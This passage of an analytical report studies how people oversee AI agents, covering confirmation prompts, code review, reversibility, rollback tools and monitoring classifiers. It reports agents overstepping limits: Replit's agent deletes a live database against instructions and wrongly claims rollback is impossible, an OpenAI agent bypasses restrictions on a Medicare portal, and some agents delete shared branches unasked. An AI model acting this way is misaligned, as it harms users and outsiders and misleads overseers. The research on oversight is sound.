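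### Whether the agent asks when it should

The testers in Anthropic's experiment saw a prompt, but an agent that decides for itself whether an action needs confirmation may not ask at all. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) reports that Operator, an agent that used a web browser on a person's behalf, made 13 errors on 100 typical requests before OpenAI added any safeguards. Users could have reversed eight of them within a few minutes. The other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe, including an email sent to the wrong person and a medication reminder set for the wrong date.

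OpenAI then trained Operator to ask for confirmation before it finalised an action such as a purchase or an email. On 607 test tasks, it asked in 92 per cent of the cases where it should have, a measure called confirmation recall. After replacing the underlying model in May, OpenAI reported 94 per cent overall and 100 per cent for financial transactions (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives 91 per cent for a later product, which OpenAI considers an underestimate, and between 99.9 and 100 per cent for critical actions such as payments and high-stakes messages. It also restates the two earlier overall results as 90.8 and 92.1 per cent, so differences of a point or two between versions mean little.

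These results suggest that developers can train an agent to ask reliably about kinds of action they have listed in advance. They don't show that users notice mistakes when the agent asks. OpenAI estimated that its safeguards, primarily confirmations, had reduced the risk from Operator's mistakes by about 90 per cent. With a recall of 92 per cent, confirmations alone could do that only if users caught about 98 per cent of the mistakes they were shown. If users caught only 13.6 per cent, the reduction would be about 12.5 per cent. A person who reads "send this email to Anna?" may well do better than a tester looking at a shell command, but confirmation recall doesn't measure how much better.

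An agent can also ask for confirmation too often. OpenAI tested GPT-5.4 Thinking for unnecessary confirmation requests, which it had previously found in GPT-5.1 Thinking and classed as deceptive. A question creates a checkpoint only if the agent waits for the answer. According to the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry, OpenAI's agent can ask the user for feedback and in some cases continue without it.

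### More code than people can review

Many organisations rely on colleagues to review an agent's finished work before using it. In software, other developers can review each pull request, a proposed set of changes, before anyone merges it into the main code.

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90 per cent of its pull requests as written by AI. The number of pull requests had risen to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers had risen to only 1.5 times its level then.

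The share of pull requests that at least one human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent. The share that a human commented on fell from about 39 to 21 per cent, while the share approved without comment stayed at about half. The share that AI tools reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent as they took over much of the work.

The percentages understate the growth in unreviewed code, because for every 100 pull requests at the start there were about 310 at the end. If the starting percentages apply to early 2025, the number with a reviewer's comment rose from 39 to about 65, so people were doing more substantive reviewing, but the number that no human reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

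He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. Developers did not undo a larger share of merged changes, and after merging AI-written code they were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. Perhaps the AI tools reviewed the code well enough, or the human reviews that disappeared had never caught much. But these measures miss undiscovered defects, and He and colleagues warn that they also miss incidents and code that is hard to maintain. The company was also unusually favourable to AI and put no limit on its use, so results may differ elsewhere.

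Public code shows a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) measured how often a human other than the author formally reviewed pull requests in open-source AI research projects. The rate stayed at about 80 per cent for pull requests without signs of AI use. It was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with such signs, but the gap disappeared after adjusting for how much each person contributed. For contributors classed as "fleet operators", whose work shows the strongest signs of automation, the rate fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024 to below 30 per cent.

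A count of reviews can also overstate how much independent human judgement was involved. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-written and human-written pull requests within the same GitHub projects. Most of the AI-written ones received no review, and AI agents did most of the reviewing of the rest. When humans took part, they were often giving an agent instructions rather than assessing its work themselves.

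In all these cases, a company that adds agents without adding reviewers will have more unchecked actions, even if its rules stay the same. If a rule requires one approval per pull request, the nominal correction frequency stays constant, but reviewers give each request less attention.

### Letting the agent decide when to stop

If human attention is scarce, an agent could save it for the moments that matter by deciding for itself when to ask, and Anthropic trains Claude to do this. According to Anthropic, the constitution that shapes Claude's training favours "raising concerns, seeking clarification, or declining to proceed" over acting on assumptions. Anthropic also puts Claude in ambiguous situations during training and reinforces the choice to pause. Claude also has to learn when not to ask, because an agent that stopped at every possible question would lose most of its usefulness.

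Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and that its questions increased faster with complexity than users' interruptions did. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some ability to judge its own uncertainty, but cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments, may ask unnecessary questions and may be affected by features such as Plan Mode.

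The doubling could happen without any judgement by the agent, because complex tasks usually take more steps. An agent that stopped to ask at random, on average once every 100 steps, would ask about twice as many questions in a 400-step task as in a 200-step one. It would be no more likely to stop before a dangerous step than before a harmless one.

Suppose that in ten of 100 tasks, an agent is about to do something its user would forbid. One agent asks a question in 20 tasks, including those ten. Another also asks in 20 tasks, but all of them are harmless, so its questions prevent none of the forbidden actions. Both agents ask equally often, so to tell them apart, researchers have to know when each should have asked. OpenAI could measure this for purchases and emails because it had decided beforehand which actions needed confirmation. In situations nobody foresaw, someone has to look at what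 the agent did and judge whether the user would have wanted it to ask.

In a sample of 500,000 completed turns, 35 per cent of Claude's stops were to offer a choice between approaches, 21 per cent to gather diagnostic information or test results, 13 per cent to clarify a vague request and 12 per cent to ask for missing credentials or access. Only 11 per cent were to get approval or confirmation before acting. The other stops may still reveal a misunderstanding, but a user who chooses between two designs for a web page hasn't checked whether the agent is about to delete something.

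In some incidents from Anthropic's internal log, an agent acted on an ambiguous request without asking what the user meant. One user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of development in the code. The agent made a list and issued a command to delete the shared copies on the server, although the user may have meant only the copies on her own machine. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, though it could have belonged to somebody else.

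Training an agent to ask when it is uncertain does little if the agent is confident and wrong, as in the off-switch model. Anthropic calls an agent's behaviour "overeager" when the agent understands the user's goal and tries to help, but takes actions the user would not have approved. Such an agent may be right about everything the user wants to achieve and still give too little weight to her wish to decide certain things herself.

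An agent that chooses its own checkpoints therefore has to recognise which actions a user would want to decide on, and care enough about her permission to stop and ask. If its values are systematically wrong in either respect, its principals won't find the error by reviewing the questions it does ask. Such checkpoints depend on the agent having precise values, which checkpoints were supposed to make less necessary.

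Auto mode moves some of this burden to the classifier. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. But like the agent, it has to determine what the user has authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented to it. A request to "clean up the PR", for example, doesn't authorise an agent to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions to correct this, but every change it tried did more harm than good.

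### Keeping control with humans

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that an agent should not set the limits of its own autonomy. They argue that the more control people give up, the greater the risks to them, and that humans should always keep some control.

Mitchell and colleagues divide systems into five levels by what the model controls. At the first level, a program only displays the model's output. At the second, the model chooses between paths a programmer wrote. At the third, it chooses a tool and the inputs to it. At the fourth, it decides which steps to take, in what order and when to stop, but can use only the functions humans gave it. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code beyond predefined constraints. They call this full autonomy and do not want developers to build systems that have it.

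They reached this conclusion by collecting claims about agents from research, marketing, industry surveys and news reports, and considering how greater autonomy would affect values such as safety, privacy and accuracy. They found many foreseeable harms from full autonomy and no clear benefit. They describe kinds of risk without estimating how often each harm would occur. Small errors can accumulate over many steps, an agent may get around a safeguard that its designers thought sufficient, and an attacker who takes over an agent with broad access can do more damage.

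Their main limit, like a ban on certain actions, doesn't depend on an attentive reviewer. If an agent has no function that deletes a database and cannot write one, it doesn't matter whether a user would have noticed the command on her sixtieth prompt. But the limit doesn't reduce the number of actions between checkpoints, so an agent at the fourth level could send a thousand emails before anyone looked.

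Mitchell and colleagues also want human judgement in high-stakes decisions. They recall an incident in 1980 in which American computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews ran to their stations, and the mistake was discovered only because people compared different warning systems. Those people had a second source of information, whereas a user who approves a command often has little except the agent's request. The 13.6 per cent catch rate suggests that such users may miss most mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that people are more likely to trust a system wrongly if it is right most of the time. Human approval may therefore become less reliable as agents improve, unless reviewers have an independent way to check.

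Keeping humans in control also means giving up some benefits of autonomy. Mitchell and colleagues accept that greater autonomy can bring more assistance and efficiency, and that some people hope agents will compensate for human error. They still argue that even a system with human-level general intelligence should remain under some human control. How much their proposal would restrict agents depends partly on what counts as a predefined constraint. Coding agents such as those that translated Bun constantly write and run new code. Developers could keep using them if a sandbox is enough of a constraint, but otherwise the proposal would rule out one of the most common uses of agents.

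A study of a software company by He and colleagues gives some idea of what would be lost. Their main estimate is that AI use raised the number of pull requests per developer by 46 per cent, though they caution that this doesn't measure the work's value and that developers chose how much to use AI. Requiring approval within a permitted tool may also reduce output. Anthropic reports that, among business customers who have adopted auto mode, its users produce about 25 per cent more pull requests, but this may be because the most productive developers are the most likely to switch it on.

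Careful approval is also slow. A person who spent 30 seconds on each of 1,000 actions would need more than eight hours, and would probably miss most of the errors by the end. Asking her only about the eight irreversible actions would avoid this, but the company, the agent or a classifier would first have to identify them.

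## Whether irreversible actions can be recognised and undone

Requiring approval only for irreversible actions depends on having a test that identifies them. *POLAR* (2026) describes a simple one from research on automated planning, which calls an action reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the initial state. This test doesn't account for how long the sequence takes, how much it costs or who sees the result in the meantime. If the state is only a list of which files exist, leaking a medical record counts as reversible because somebody can delete the leaked copy.

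*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets stricter conditions for exact restoration. Somebody must have recorded the earlier state in full, whoever is responsible for the action must be able to restore that state without another person's help, and nobody outside can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. An action that fails these conditions may still be compensable, meaning that a further action can reach an acceptable state at a limited and predictable cost.

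The same action can meet the conditions on one computer and fail them on another. Waghmare and Sufi entered drafts into web forms in three browsers, closed the tab and reopened it with the browser's own command. Unsaved text in an ordinary text box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Unsaved text in an editor with formatting didn't come back in any of them. When the page itself had saved every change, all three browsers recovered the full text.

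*Revisable by Design* (2026) gives each task a "reversibility ratio", which depends on the agent's tools and is known before the work begins. The browser tests suggest that a list of tools is not enough to calculate this ratio, because whether anyone could recover a draft after the same "close tab" action depended on how the page had stored it.

### Five actions compared

Reversibility also depends on how soon somebody notices the mistake and on who pays to repair it:

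| Action | What people can restore | By when | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit under version control | The earlier text, exactly | While the history exists | The developer, plus anyone who has built on the edit |
| Deleted database, with a backup | Everything up to the last backup | Until the backup expires | The company and customers whose recent records are gone |
| Deleted database, without a backup | Only what exists elsewhere | No fixed limit, but other copies may disappear | The company and its customers |
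| Sent email | Nothing, though a correction may limit the harm | Before the mail service delivers it | The sender, the recipient and anyone the email describes |
| Payment | The money, if the recipient or a bank returns it | Until the refund period ends | The payer, unless the seller or bank covers the loss |
| Disclosure of personal records | Limits on further access, but not secrecy | Before anyone outside reads them | Mainly the people the records describe |

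The edit is the easiest to reverse, but the usual method can still go wrong. Waghmare and Sufi tested a command that removes the latest commit in Git, the most common version control program. It worked when the agent's commit was the latest, but if a colleague had committed something afterwards, it took the colleague's commit off the branch and left the agent's in place. A simple safeguard prevented this by checking whether the agent's commit was still the latest and refusing to undo anything if it wasn't.

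A backup makes deleting a database partly reversible. If a shop takes 40 orders an hour, backs up its database at midnight and loses it at three in the afternoon, it can recover everything except that day's 600 orders. The backup also has to last until someone notices the deletion. If an agent deletes only a table that people consult once a quarter, and backups expire after 30 days, the shop may notice too late to recover it.

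*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a system could save a copy of each email before an agent deletes it, which would make the deletion reversible. Saving a copy would not undo sending an email once it has reached the wrong person.

A refund returns the money but may not undo the payment's other effects. Suppose an agent overpays a supplier by $5,000, and the company then can't pay its staff on Friday. A refund on Monday corrects the supplier's account, but some employees may already have missed a rent payment.

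Nobody can replace a disclosed medical history the way a bank replaces a stolen card number. The principals may consider the harm from a disclosure acceptable because it falls mostly on other people. A deployer who classifies actions by how much harm they cause therefore has to decide which people to include.

### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent to make no more changes, but it deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. According to Lemkin's posts at the time, the agent told him that a rollback was impossible. He tried one anyway and got the data back. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised, said the company had backups and announced that it would keep development databases separate from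 live ones.

The agent said the deletion could not be undone, but a saved copy existed. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have rebuilt the records by hand and let the saved copy expire. The opposite mistake would be more dangerous, because an agent that wrongly thinks a backup exists has less reason to ask before deleting something. An agent that is meant to ask only before irreversible actions needs accurate information about its principals' backups as well as respect for their wishes.

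### How rollback works

Patil and colleagues made an early case for letting agents act first and having people check the results. They argued that people often find it easier to judge a result than the code that would produce it. For this to be safe, a user must be able to undo a bad result or know in advance how much damage it could do.

The most direct method is a snapshot. The system saves the current state, the agent acts, a person looks at the result, and the system keeps the new state or restores the old one. GoEX does this for files with version control. For databases, it can hold the agent's changes in an uncommitted transaction until the user accepts or cancels them. This guarantees that the user can undo the changes, but it slows the database and may make other users wait.

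*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves a snapshot of the agent's workspace files and its context, the text it is working from, at each decision. When the agent judges that it can make no more progress, it chooses an earlier snapshot, writes a note about what it has learned and resumes from there.

Rewinding an agent to an earlier state was tested on 82 engineering tasks, each with a hidden checklist of requirements. Agents that could only carry on from their current state completed 62 per cent of the tasks with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 34 per cent with a smaller version of it. With both models, rewinding did better than carrying on, restarting the task with notes from earlier attempts, or having a second model reject unsafe actions.

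These results are about finishing tasks. The agent rewinds only when it thinks it is failing, so an agent that is successfully pursuing a proxy objective has no reason to rewind, and a person would have to notice the problem. The snapshots also cover only the workspace, so rewinding can restore a deleted file but can't cancel a request the agent has already sent to an outside service.

Restoring a snapshot can also remove too much. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests on text files, a later edit changed a different paragraph from the one the agent had changed. Restoring the snapshot erased both edits every time. A merge that compared the original, the agent's version and the latest version removed only the agent's edit. When both edits had changed the same line, the merge stopped and left the file unchanged. The longer a mistake goes uncorrected, the more later work a rollback may destroy.

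An inverse operation reverses one action instead of restoring the whole state. For example, the inverse of creating a database table is deleting it. But if a colleague has added a row to the new table, deleting the table also destroys that row. The database then looks as it did before the agent acted, so a test that only compared the two states would pass.

Undoing an action also requires finding the right inverse. In GoEX, developers can list pairs of actions and inverses themselves or let a language model propose them. Patil and colleagues note that deleting a message is not a precise enough inverse of sending one, because the delete command might also specify how many messages to remove. For databases, their system tests a proposed pair on a small mock-up that the model writes. For other services, it records whether each reversal worked, so that the model is wrong at most once. Learning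 from a failed reversal is reasonable for a chat message, but a company can't safely find out by trial which large payments it can reverse. *GoEX* describes a design and reports no success rates.

Some actions have no inverse, but a compensating action can make up for them. In database research, a saga is a series of steps that each have a compensating action. *SagaLLM* (2025) applies this idea to agents by recording the inputs, outputs and reasoning of each step. If the work fails, it uses these records to carry out the compensating actions in a suitable order. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) objects that SagaLLM relies on a language model to choose each compensating action and supply its details, which the model can get wrong. For example, an agent that booked the wrong hotel might then cancel the wrong booking.

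A system also has to decide when to reverse an action. *POLAR* describes STRATUS, which records an agent's actions and uses a single score for the severity of a problem to decide whether to keep or reverse them. That score is also a proxy objective, so STRATUS may keep a change whose harm the score doesn't measure.

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these methods. In its example, an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car and then emails a confirmation. Atomix lets the bookings go through at once because it can cancel them, though the hotel charges a cancellation fee. It holds the email back until the other steps have succeeded. If the flight booking fails, it cancels the other bookings and discards the email.

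If nobody can reverse or compensate for an action, people can only limit the damage in advance. Patil and colleagues suggest that a user could let an agent read her email but not send any. Like any ban, this lowers q, but she would have to send every email herself.

### How often undoing works

Mohammadi and colleagues tested Atomix on simulated customer-service tasks for a shop, giving each of the agent's tool calls a 30 per cent chance of a fault. Atomix completed 17 of 30 tasks without leaving duplicate or half-finished effects. A method that replayed saved checkpoints completed 16, and six other methods completed at most two each. In a separate test, Atomix blocked all 500 emails that should not have gone out and released all 500 that should have.

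The email result depends on correct labels. Developers have to declare which tools are irreversible, and if they label one as reversible by mistake, Atomix runs it immediately. Atomix also doesn't judge whether a plan is what the user wanted, so if every step of a mistaken plan succeeds, the email goes out. Developers can add their own check just before the email is sent, which would be a natural place for human approval.

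*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) studied a fault in which an outside service carries out an action but its confirmation never arrives. An agent that has tried to renew a subscription then doesn't know whether it has paid. In the main study, agents attempted 12 business workflows in 2,880 pairs of runs, each pair consisting of a normal run and one with the fault. They completed 84 per cent of the normal runs. When they completed the normal run, they completed the faulty one 47 per cent of the time. Agents that simply tried again duplicated a payment or some other effect in 53 per cent of the faulty runs.

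An agent can avoid duplicating an action when it retries by attaching a unique key to each request, provided the service ignores any second request with the same key. On two payment tasks, this raised the recovery rates from 40 and 65 per cent to 100 per cent. But only three of the 12 workflows used services that recognised such keys. In five of the others, retrying produced a duplicate every time.

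Keeping a private log of its actions barely helped an agent recover, because the log couldn't show whether the service had acted on a request. Agents with a log recovered 44 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for those that simply tried again. *Agent libOS* (2026) similarly concludes from earlier systems that a local record is not enough to control effects outside the system.

The main study used two small language models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters. Sah and colleagues found the same gap between normal and faulty runs with commercial models, but they caused the faults themselves, so their figures don't measure how often people can reverse an action that an agent should never have taken. However, the results show that an agent trying to repair a reversible situation can end up causing two payments.

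### What the 0.8 per cent estimate leaves out

The counting model's rate of eight irreversible actions per 1,000 matches an estimate by Anthropic. In a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's public API, 0.8 per cent (about 8,000) appeared to be irreversible. Anthropic gives the example of sending an email to a customer.

The figure relies on Claude's classification of the calls, which Anthropic checked against internal data where it could. If even one in 100 of the calls that Claude considered reversible was irreversible, the true share of irreversible calls would be about 1.8 per cent. In the counting model, an agent would then take 18 irreversible actions in every 1,000 instead of eight, and the tolerable error rate would fall from about 0.13 to about 0.06 per cent.

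People and software disagree about such labels much more often than that. Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools by how easily somebody could undo their effects. They could compare 481 of these labels with ones derived from the tools' own descriptions, and 118 differed. Sufi then reviewed 150 tools, mostly by checking ratings that an AI system had proposed. He rated 148 of them, agreeing with the original label for 75 and judging 67 to be harder to undo than the label indicated. Some of the disagreement was about whether to count outsiders who might see a change. A review by one coauthor can't establish which labels are right, but it does show how much the labels depend on the definition used.

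Claude also judged each call separately, using only the instructions and conversation up to that point, which may not be enough to judge it correctly. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, gives the example of a command that runs a script. Whether the command is safe depends on what the script contains, so Cursor lets its classifier open the file before deciding.

The estimate also counts calls rather than jobs. Suppose one agent edits software in 120 calls, all of them reversible, and another makes five calls to answer a customer, the last of which sends an email. One call in 125 (0.8 per cent) is irreversible, but one of the two jobs includes an irreversible call. Anthropic notes that its sample over-represents work with many repeated steps, such as editing files. A company whose agents mainly write to customers should expect a much higher share of irreversible calls.

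Some of the calls came from tests or simulations. Anthropic couldn't separate these from live work, and it suspects that many of the riskiest calls were security tests. Removing the tests and simulations could raise or lower the estimate. The figure is therefore a reasonable first guess for coding agents like those in the sample, but a deployer should measure q for its own agents.

### Steps that are harmless on their own

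Anthropic saw only separate calls, so it couldn't tell what they did together. An agent might read a private file, which changes nothing, and then open a web page, which usually changes nothing either. But if the request for the page includes text from the file, the agent has disclosed that text to whoever runs the website.

Waghmare and Sufi tested a rule that, once an agent has read any data, requires approval for every call that could send data out, unless the destination is on an approved list. They applied it to recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, some of which contained attacks. They could trace 29 successful attacks to a particular action, and the rule would have required approval before all 29 actions. A rule that mainly required approval for calls that change something would have required it before 18 of those actions. In 1,209 harmless runs, the first rule would have resulted in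 1,904 approval requests, only nine more than the second.

The whole improvement came from treating web pages as a possible way for data to leave. Waghmare and Sufi also left out 18 other successful attacks because they couldn't tell which action had done the harm. Still, the result suggests that software can recognise some dangerous combinations if somebody has described them in advance.

Gradual change is harder to recognise. Christiano imagined a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. He thought AI could still do great harm there if people didn't understand what it was doing, because things could get worse in a thousand small steps.

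Suppose a purchasing agent gradually moves a company's orders from a local supplier to a cheaper one abroad. The company can cancel any order within a week. After 1,000 orders, the local supplier closes and its staff find other jobs. The company can still cancel the latest order, but it can't bring the supplier back. If losing the supplier costs the company $1 million and every order contributed equally, each order did $1,000 of harm. A rule requiring approval for decisions with more than $5,000 at stake would not have caught any of them.

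The harm might also be concentrated in one order. If the supplier could have survived the loss of 599 orders but not 600, the 600th caused nearly all the damage. It looked the same as the others, and nothing in the agent's records would have marked it as irreversible. Christiano's low-stakes bound doesn't solve this problem, because it assumes that developers know the true value of each decision, and a manager who looks at one order sees only a good price.

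More frequent checkpoints may therefore achieve little here, because a manager who approved every order separately could still approve all 1,000. She would do better to compare the present with a fixed point in the past. If she checked after every 100 orders how much business each supplier had lost since January, she would have five chances to notice the decline before the 600th order. If she compared each month only with the month before, the change might never look large. But she would have to know that the supplier's survival mattered, and measure it, before the agent's work threatened it.

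### The Medicare files

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent was researching public medical spending in Australia. It bypassed restrictions on a statistics portal run by Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme, and gained access to non-public files, as Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports. OpenAI said its review found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said there was no evidence of a broader compromise of the network.

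The access took weeks to discover. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), it took place on 19 June, Australian time, and people at OpenAI had noted it by 12 August, 54 days later. OpenAI emailed the Australian government on 10 September, 83 days after the access. The government's own systems had failed to detect it, and Albanese said the investigation would examine why.

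A backup would not have helped, because the problem was who had obtained the files. OpenAI could delete its copies and the government could close the gap in the portal, but neither could make the files confidential again. A classifier that looks for changes to files or databases could easily have labelled the agent's actions as harmless reading.

OpenAI also found that its models had been active on several Australian government websites and services while trying to look up answers. This looks more like a systematic value error than a slip, with finding the answer outweighing respect for a restriction, though the models may instead have repeatedly misunderstood what was public. Either way, the long delay gave them more time to repeat the mistake.

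The Australian government was not one of the agent's principals, so it had no chance to approve the agent's actions. It could not respond until somebody told it what had happened, so the delay that mattered to it was the 83 days before the email, however often OpenAI reviewed its agents.

If OpenAI's account is right, the lasting harm may be small. Disclosures of personal records can be much worse, as earlier breaches in Australia show. Cyprus Mail reports that a 2022 breach at the insurer Medibank exposed personal and health claims data on about 9.7 million people. Another breach, at the electronic prescription service MediSecure, affected about 12.9 million people, and its scale eventually forced the company into administration.

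### Where the claim gives usable guidance

The claim is easiest to apply when the principals own everything the agent can change, keep tested backups and control the only route by which its work reaches anyone else. Examples include developing software on a separate branch, as in the Bun port before its code was merged, drafting documents and analysing a copy of a database. In such work q is close to zero until somebody releases the result, so an agent can take many actions between checkpoints even if its values are only roughly right.

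It can also be useful for work that involves easily recognised irreversible actions. A company can't take back a sent email and may not recover a payment, but it can make the agent use a particular tool for each and count the uses. The company can then estimate n, q and L, require approval for those actions or limit their size. For refundable purchases and bookings, it can follow the ledger rule and review the agent's work before the refund period ends.

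The claim is much less useful for an agent that researches freely on the internet, combines confidential data with outside services or manages a company's suppliers for years. In such work an irreversible step can look like reading a page or placing an ordinary order, so nobody can count these steps reliably. A company can sometimes change the job, such as by giving a research agent saved copies of public pages and no internet connection. Otherwise it has no reliable value of q for the formula and can't work out how precisely the agent's values must be aligned.
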